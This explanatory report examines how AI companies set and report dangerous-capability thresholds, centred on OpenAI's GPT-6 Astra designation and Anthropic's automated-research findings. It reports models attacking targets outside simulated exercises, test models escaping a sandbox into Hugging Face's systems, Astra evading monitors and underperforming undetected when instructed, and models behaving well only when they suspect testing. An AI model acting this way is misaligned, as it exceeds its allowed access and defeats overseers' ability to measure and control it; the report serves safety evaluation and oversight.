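| AISI | Alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as intended, and how easily others can monitor it | At launch, in the system card, with a fuller report on alignment on 28 September |
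| AISI | Hacking capability | 1 December |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | At launch, in the system card |
| SecureBio | Biological capability and safeguards | At launch, in the system card |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | At launch, in the system card |
| Four unnamed firms | Ways around the safeguards | At launch, in the system card |

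OpenAI announced Astra's Critical designation before any government body had published a test of the model's hacking capability, although it had promised on 7 August to work with governments on testing. A government may have run tests privately, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's own results and, from 3 September, its summary of Irregular's results.

AISI's alignment test is particularly easy to mistake for a capability test because it also involved hacking. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated security exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, to see whether Astra would attack targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. These figures measure Astra's tendency to attack outside targets, which the Critical threshold doesn't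 cover.

After launch, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The summary in the system card had given Astra's rate but no comparison with earlier models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives a much higher rate than the 12% that follows from 60 out of 499. The two rates can't describe the same set of runs, so anyone quoting one should name the report it comes from.

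The testers were cautious about how much they had learned. Astra often suspected that AISI's exercises were simulated, and the institute couldn't yet tell how much this affected the model's behaviour. Apollo had three days for testing and did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw substantial evidence either way.

### What the designation cost OpenAI

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was still dealing with the incident when it began to suspect that Astra was Critical. As a result, headlines about a pause mixed the consequences of the incident with those of the suspicion about Astra.

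The two-week pause was mainly a response to the Hugging Face incident. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that after the incident it had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to harden its systems. The company had told reporters in August, according to Fortune, that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the safeguards as a whole, but OpenAI would presumably have paused even if Astra had been weak at hacking.

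The suspicion about Astra led to different measures. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its stricter security rules, and on 7 August it began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It already required monitoring of training and tests that involved tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The pause and the expanded monitoring are the clearest examples of a tier triggering action, because the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even inside the company.

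The delay to larger training runs for future versions of Astra is harder to attribute to one cause, because OpenAI had given both the incident and Astra's capabilities as reasons for slowing down. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August, four days before it announced the firm designation. Most of the delay came from its earlier statement that it couldn't rule out Critical. When it announced the firm designation, it had done much of the expensive work and was about to start selling the model.

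Some burdens continued after launch. OpenAI said its internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also introduced a similar system for customers who use Astra with tools, which it said requires significant computing power. It warned that this system could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Limits on hacking functions are a smaller sacrifice than they might seem. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access programme for approved defenders. But the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated only High, had completed 5%, so most customers had already lost this function at the lower tier. Under the Critical tier, defenders also had to wait, because OpenAI first opened advanced security work to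 a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow.

OpenAI didn't publish how much money or time it lost to any of this. The delay probably did hurt its competitive position, since Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out. But the designation is a weaker costly signal than "OpenAI paused training for two weeks" suggests, because a fair estimate of what OpenAI gave up would leave out whatever it would have done after Hugging Face anyway.

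### The same score in safety posts and product posts

In its safety announcement of 1 September, OpenAI reported Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, then immediately gave its concern about contamination and the result on newer flaws. In the opening of its launch post two days later, OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the test but mentioned neither the concern nor the result on newer flaws.

A test is saturated when models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. This is a defect in a safety test, and OpenAI had just retired two older hacking tests because of it. Yet its launch post presented saturation as an achievement. OpenAI reported the score accurately in both places, but buyers who read only the opening of the launch post would not have learned that OpenAI thought the score might be inflated.

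A third document from launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), gives the Critical designation but no hacking score. Only the system card has the label, the scores and the reasons for doubt in one place. The card showed the earlier comparison in a chart, and OpenAI wrote out the 31.5% figure only in an appendix it added on 22 September.

Some press coverage put Astra's results in better proportion than the launch post's opening did. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported the perfect score alongside Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym. That test has 869 challenges and gives no partial credit, so a better model could still score much higher.

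The claim that Astra was the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" left out even more context. The system card compares Astra's alignment only with that of OpenAI's earlier models, so it can't show that Astra is better aligned than a rival's model. OpenAI also acknowledged in the safety overview that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. Six days after launch, OpenAI revised the card to stress that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

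### How OpenAI classified its other models in 2026

OpenAI's models' scores on capture-the-flag hacking tasks rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, the company wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High tier.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3 Codex, which specialised in programming. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed on 5 March and was the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High hacking capability, according to *GPT-5.4 System Card*, an outside summary of OpenAI's document. Some secondary reports wrongly name GPT-5.6 Sol as the first High model. The error may come from misreading OpenAI's 7 August announcement, which mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol as one of several earlier models that the company had assessed at that tier.

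Astra's designation did not extend to the rest of the GPT-6 family. On 22 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna as High for cybersecurity, below Critical. GPT-6 Sol was not clearly better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. In an internal test of software similar to OpenAI's own, it broke through 1 of 22 targets, while Astra broke through 10. A buyer therefore can't determine a model's tier from the name "GPT-6". A product with a new name may also run on a model that OpenAI has already classified. For example, dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched a week later, run on Astra.

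OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its perfect record on Zero Energy in AISI's testing would make a rating below Critical hard to defend, but OpenAI assigns its own tiers, so AISI's result is not a classification. Anyone citing a tier for GPT-6.2 Astra should take it from that model's system card, since neither the Astra name nor an outside test score is enough to establish it.

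## Checking a claim that a threshold has not been crossed

A single working exploit shows that a model can write exploits. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, it may have failed by chance, or the testers may have set it up poorly. A company that reports a model as below a safety threshold has to rule out chance and poor setup. Most system cards contain several below-threshold findings, which attract much less attention than a designation like Astra's.

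### What a run of failures can show

Suppose a model fails a task in all 20 test attempts. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 20 straight failures would be (1 − p)^20. By convention, testers set the upper limit on p at the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 0.14 here. So at 95% confidence, the model might still succeed up to 14% of the time. With no successes in 60 attempts, the limit falls to about 5%, and lowering it to 1% would take roughly 300 straight failures. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limits.

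A 5% success rate is less reassuring when someone can try many times. A criminal who makes 60 attempts with a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of at least one success. If the first failure would get the criminal caught, the 5% matters much less. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the real task. Sixty attempts at one puzzle are also weak evidence of how the model would do on other puzzles.

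Weak elicitation is a worse problem than a small sample, because running more trials doesn't fix it. A model that succeeds on 5% of single attempts will succeed about 40% of the time if testers let it try ten times and keep the best result. Allowing repeated attempts in this way is one of the basic techniques that some of Anthropic's 2024 tests lacked. A company could run 300 trials without the right tools and get a very precise estimate that still doesn't show whether the model has crossed the threshold, which is about what it can do with those tools.

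A company can allow for such errors by testing with a margin, so that it gets a warning well before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for such a margin, a "6x scaling buffer". In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. It had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions instead. A model may also underperform on purpose, and OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when told to.

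*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer from the research institute MIRI, concludes that tests give "a lower bound on capabilities, not an upper bound". It finds that none of five companies' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 properly allowed for dangerous capabilities that the tests might miss. It also adds missing qualifications to the companies' sentences, changing models that "pose" severe risks to models that the company assesses to pose them. Readers can add similar qualifications to an announcement, because "below the threshold" usually means "below the threshold as far as our tests can tell".

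Their general point is slightly too strong, because repeated failure on deliberately easy tasks is evidence that a well-equipped model lacks the capability. But fewer and fewer tests are hard enough that the best models still fail them.

### Tests that models outgrow

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested. METR could not set an upper limit, which would have required building more hard tasks.

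METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Its results also looked roughly in line with the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic supplied a little extra evidence for this. METR added that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

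This judgment seems fair, but it depends on the trend holding, and Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at writing exploits. A model could make a similar jump in research skills while the tests were too easy to show it. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

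### Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its old threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Some of that subjectivity came from asking staff. In a risk report the same month, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of employees who used the model. The survey was sensible, because the employees do the work in question and no benchmark covers all of it. But people judge their own productivity badly. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers, the median worker thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR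 saw reasons to doubt gains of that size.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report's section on automated research and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to the survey's framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a no.

The miscount barely changes the arithmetic. Suppose nine of ten people asked say no and one doesn't reply. The 95% upper limit on the share of similar staff who would say yes is about 28% with nine noes and 26% with ten. But the missing person might have said yes, and then Anthropic could not have reported that everyone said no. METR's more serious objection was that the argument covered only full automation. AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before it replaced anyone.

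METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those areas. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) relied on similar evidence in March. It accepted that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but METR would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Evidence from public use can help someone judge the model in May, but Anthropic could not have had it in February, when it was deciding whether to release the model.

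A negative finding also covers only the models it names. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the February conclusion nor the review itself applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of it since 24 February. By the time METR published, the finding it had checked no longer covered Anthropic's best model.

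### How "not yet" became "met"

In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of the research threshold. In August, it reached the same conclusion about its models as of mid-July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. According to a summary on the investing site Webull, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. The company lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

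One remaining measure was a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview, so the test may not track overall ability closely. A reader also needs to know what score would indicate that a model had reached the threshold, since 62.8% could be close to that score or far from it.

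Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", with the private version of the report that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

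Suppose a company's best estimate is 1.9, and it thinks there is a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. It could honestly write either "not yet by a factor of 2" or that it can't rule out a factor of 2. Under a safety framework, these two statements can have opposite consequences. Anthropic deserves credit for telling the public that its confidence had fallen, but the public could not tell how close the call was.

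In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. Both can be true because METR describes the threshold as an early warning, which is supposed to come before the risk is high.

The second document covers how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate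 was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That share matters because Anthropic's threshold, which it reworded in April, concerns a doubling of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to only about 1.7 times what it was. A company could therefore report that progress has nearly doubled and that automation has not doubled it. Both the 1.9 and the 80% are uncertain enough that the true speedup from AI could be above or below two times.

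Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Later in November, Anthropic declared in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold.

### Setting market claims beside safety findings

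A company often describes the same skill to customers and investors in one document and to safety readers in another. A reader can check that the two statements cover the same period and the same models, then work out what would have to be true for both to hold. If no plausible explanation reconciles them, at least one is misleading.

| What the company told the public or investors | Its nearest finding on the threshold |
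|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 | August: research not yet twice as fast, threshold not met |
| Anthropic: Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August | August: the same finding |
| Anthropic, in its November prospectus: the company has met the threshold | The day before, in a system card: Claude Mythos 5.2 not considered to have met it |
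| OpenAI, in September: it has met its goal of an automated research intern | September: GPT-6 Astra below High in self-improvement |

The code figure measures a share of code, not speed, so a high figure doesn't have to mean a huge acceleration. Suppose writing code takes up 40 of every 100 hours of research, and Claude cuts those 40 hours to 4. The other 60 hours still go on choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and arguing about the results. The total falls to 64 hours, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time at all, the speed-up would be less than 1.7 times.

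The 26% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on ratings by its models, and it covers work that Claude led under human supervision. If that work took people no time, 100 hours of research would fall to 74, a speed-up of about 1.35. But Claude also helps with work that people lead. If it made the remaining 74 hours go 1.5 times as fast, they would shrink to about 49, and the overall speed-up would just pass two. So the 26% figure neither supports nor contradicts the August finding. A better check would compare how much human time a typical project takes now with how much it took a year ago.

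Critics of Anthropic also cite the 26%. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies from a safety perspective. Calvin counts Claude's leading role in development among the signs that Anthropic is speeding up AI, and Dario Amodei replied that it was ordinary business. The same figure may impress investors and seriously worry readers concerned with safety, so it isn't enough to ask which audience the company published it for.

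Anthropic's two November statements are consistent, even though they look more contradictory than the others. As Zinner pointed out, the prospectus covers the company's overall direction, and the system card covers only one model.

OpenAI's pair also passes, but more narrowly. An intern who can do well-defined tasks under supervision is less useful than the strong mid-career engineer in OpenAI's High threshold. But the gap between a good intern and a mid-career engineer is small enough that a reader should check it, by looking for tasks that such an engineer could do and the automated intern could not. If the reader finds none, the two statements differ mainly because OpenAI chose the word "intern".

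A company would fail the test if it told investors that automation had doubled its research pace and told safety readers that it hadn't, using the same measure for the same months. None of these four pairs contains such a contradiction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds METR's estimate of a doubled pace consistent with what both companies had been saying. This is some evidence that their bolder claims were not just sales talk, but it also makes their negative findings look less secure.

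### Applying safeguards without deciding

In a precautionary designation, a company applies a tier's protections to a model without concluding whether the model has reached that tier. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having determined that the model had crossed the weapons threshold that required them. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

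Designations like these let a company act before the evidence is complete. Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months later. If it had waited for that evidence and the model had been dangerous, people would have been using it without safeguards all that time. The approach also takes some pressure off the testers, because the company no longer needs a reassuring result from them before it can sell the model.

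Acting on a suspicion that a model has crossed a threshold works only when the safeguards are practical for the company. If a tier requires a pause, acting on a suspicion is as burdensome as acting on proof, and the company again has a reason to understate the model's capabilities. For automated research, Anthropic found a less burdensome approach. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage risk reports for all clearly stronger frontier models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced that the model had not crossed the threshold. The report was close to the affirmative case that crossing the threshold would have required, though Anthropic maintained that it was not required to do this work.

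The drawback is that a tier no longer has a single meaning. Two companies with identical models could give them different labels if one has tests good enough to rule out the High tier and the other, with poor tests, applies the High label as a precaution. A customer comparing the labels would wrongly think the second company had the stronger model. If a company's models move up a tier over two years, the models may have improved or the company's tests may have stopped working, and usually both have happened. A reader can recover some of the meaning by checking whether the company wrote that a model "meets" a threshold or that the company "cannot rule out" that it does.

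A precautionary label also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards are running everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The company first deployed models with those filters in May 2025, but the filters did not cover chats with its contractors until April 2026. For those eleven months, the ASL-3 label did not fully describe Anthropic's actual protections, though the gap doesn't show that any contractor misused a model.

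### METR's review of a claim of low risk

Anthropic also makes negative claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In August 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating from "very low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

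A claim that a threshold has not been crossed combines several judgments. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning dangerous skills they could use or hide without anyone noticing. It also argued that severe hidden misalignment across many situations was very unlikely, partly because its tests of the models' behaviour had not found any, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. It rated successful mitigation as only "somewhat likely" in the worst case, a model with hidden misalignment throughout.

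Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

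Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

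A reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, enough capability to cause the harm, and a failure of the safeguards. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the overall risk is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose a reviewer accepts the 10% for capability but thinks the evidence on the other two is so weak that each could just as well be 50%. The risk becomes 2.5%, which is 25 times higher, and almost all of the remaining reassurance comes from the model not being capable enough. In the same way, Jurkovic and colleagues could agree that the risk was low in July without trusting Anthropic's argument as a way to tell when it stopped being low.

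Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass an alignment assessment and still be dangerous in use. METR (2026) had already named this as its main disagreement with Anthropic when it reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 in March. The weakness matters more as models improve, because the company can rely less on the argument that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous and has to rely more on alignment tests. Keeping a model like Model 2 off the market doesn't remove the problem, because Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use of its models than from use inside the company.

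## Setting thresholds and reporting tests so that outsiders can check them

OpenAI had never said how many products counted as "many", so more testing could not have settled whether Astra had broken into that many. A company can avoid this kind of dispute by writing down, before it tests a model, what it will measure and which result would prove its claim wrong.

### What a threshold can measure

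Companies and standard-setters have five main options, and a company can bend each of them in either direction.

| Measure | How a company could inflate it | How a company could deflate it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Train a weak model for longer than it needs | Build a smaller model that is just as capable | Badly, because better methods get the same skill from less computing power |
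| Benchmark score | Let the model train on the answers | Use weak elicitation or an easy format that hides progress | Fastest, because models soon score near the top |
| Help to novices, compared with a control group | Give the control group poor tools | Give novices too little time or training with the model | Slowly, if the control group's tools stay the same |
| Expert judgment | Consult experts who are already alarmed | Consult sceptics, or ask leading questions | Slowly, though experts' standards can drift |
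| Estimated risk | Assume many attackers and weak defences | Assume few attackers and strong safeguards | Slowly, though the estimate needs constant revision |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends using computing power only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine. It describes estimated risk as the most direct measure but also the hardest to use. Aviation regulators can limit the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail, and AI has no such records. Suppose analysts estimate that between 10 and 1,000 people a year would try to use a model in an attack, and that each would have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks would then range from one every thousand years to ten a year. A company could put its model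 on either side of almost any limit by choosing its assumptions.

Benchmark scores depend heavily on the format of the test, even though they look more objective. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for o3, a model from April 2025. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later made both models identify every correct answer, and this harder format showed an improvement that the easier one had hidden, with o3 scoring 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the system card came out, so OpenAI had not ignored any instructions.

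A trial that compares novices with and without the model measures the danger more directly, but such trials are slow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) therefore suggests starting with quicker tests. A developer can first check whether the new model is weaker than one already judged safe, then whether it has the skills whose lack experts think holds attackers back.

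For biology, the best threshold is based on measurements of how much a model helps novices, and benchmarks are more useful as an early warning. Hacking needs a different measure because a model may carry out a whole attack alone. A count of successful attacks on products named in advance would be about as hard to dispute as the biology measure.

### Shared definitions, and who writes them

The Frontier Model Forum's definitions would constrain its own members, which in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that these companies largely shared one threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

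The companies agreed on less than this suggests. They wrote "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help without specifying an amount, and the Forum acknowledged that this makes their thresholds harder to compare. They also used different baselines. At the time, OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available. The same model could therefore reach one company's threshold but not another's.

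A moving baseline also allows what the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls "risk creep". Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon, and a company counts a doubling of that chance as significant. Six models come out, and each raises the chance by 30% over the one before. No model doubles the chance compared with its predecessor, so none crosses the threshold, but by the sixth the novice's chance is nearly 5%. If the company had compared each model with the original 1%, the third would have crossed the threshold.

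The Forum has since covered hacking too, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its first report on applying frameworks to a single area of risk. The Forum's papers survey what members do and suggest improvements, but they don't require any member to adopt a definition.

Governments have agreed more on how to run tests than on what the results mean. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on choosing and running automated tests, including elicitation. The network's ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. The guidance doesn't cover trials that measure how much a model helps people, or how to interpret results, so two members could run the same test the same way and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. In January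 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, opened for comment a draft that covers similar ground, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which is voluntary for companies.

An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go further and have government agencies set a "common hazard scale" with required safeguards at each level. It models the scale on the US categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would have six months to publish levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. That deadline seems optimistic, given that six companies could not agree on what "significant" means for biology alone.

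The most detailed attempt at a shared scale rates jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Anthropic published a draft of this Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in the summer of 2026, with five levels from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak gets points for how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero overall. Raters can raise the calculated level but can't lower it, which makes it harder to understate a jailbreak's severity but still possible to exaggerate it.

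A rating needs a date because it is measured against what other tools can do, and that baseline changes. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a very serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

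By November, the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the rating to CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws. Such a scale could help companies and governments discuss a failed safeguard in the same terms. It doesn't define a capability tier, because it rates jailbreaks rather than the models themselves.

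### What a test report should disclose

Even a precise threshold is little use if the company doesn't explain how it tested the model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Among other things, a company should report:

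- the scores that would indicate that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether the company chose them before the test
- an example question with an answer
- the version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and computing limits that testers used
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result
- how human experts did on the same test, or another comparison
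- what evidence would have changed the conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them

One sample passage in the standard shows how a company can tell readers what a score would mean before they see it. The company states that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, because novices score 60% and the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and would call for more tests.

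STREAM grades how well a company reports its tests, not how safe the model is. A company could earn full marks for thoroughly reporting a bad test, but readers could then see that the test was bad.

Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to three system cards from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed then available. OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. None of the cards gave an example question, full details of elicitation or the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion.

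In its model card, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had faced a harder format on one test. Readers of the original card could see steady progress, but not that the model had caught up with experts on these tests.

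These scores are too old to show how the 2026 cards would do. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and varied work with outside testers. But a company can run many tests and still report each one too briefly for anyone to check.

Newer guidance extends the same ideas beyond biology. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and to give a confidence interval with almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions could plausibly be between 74% and 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a common format for many kinds of AI test and a public record in which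 anyone can report a wrong or missing number. All of this guidance is voluntary.

### A model announcement

Here is how a company could put these pieces together for an invented model called Heron, which might help novices make a biological weapon. The company publishes eight items before the test:

1. Wording: Heron reaches the threshold if it raises the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in for the task by at least 15 percentage points. Novices are science graduates with no laboratory experience.
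2. Test and baseline: 200 novices have eight weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, can use Heron. Everyone can use textbooks and search engines, and nobody can use any other AI.
3. Elicitation: Heron runs with its safeguards off and with laboratory software, and its users get two days of training.
4. Errors: The company will give a 95% confidence interval. If the whole interval is above 15 points, Heron has crossed the threshold, and if the whole interval is below 15, it has not. Otherwise the company "cannot rule out" a crossing. It will also report how often graders pass work that they should have failed.
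5. Tester: An outside laboratory runs the trial and publishes the result, and the company pays for it. The graders don't know who used Heron.
6. Withheld: The company keeps the organism and the procedure secret because they could help an attacker. A government institute reviews them and publishes a statement on whether the task is a fair stand-in.
7. Consequence: If Heron crosses, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company adds filters and stronger security before release.
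8. Next check: The company repeats the assessment after any major upgrade to the model or its tools, and within six months in any case.

After the trial, the company adds the results. The table shows one set of results for a crossing and one for a non-crossing.

| | Crossing | Non-crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with Heron | 40 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Successes without Heron | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
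| Estimated help | 30 points (interval 19 to 41) | 2 points (interval −7 to 11) |
| Failed work that graders wrongly passed | 1 of 50 samples | 1 of 50 samples |
| Announcement | "Heron meets the threshold" | "Heron did not meet the threshold in this trial" |
| Consequence | Filters and stronger security before release | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| Next check | After a major upgrade, or in six months | After a major upgrade, or in six months |

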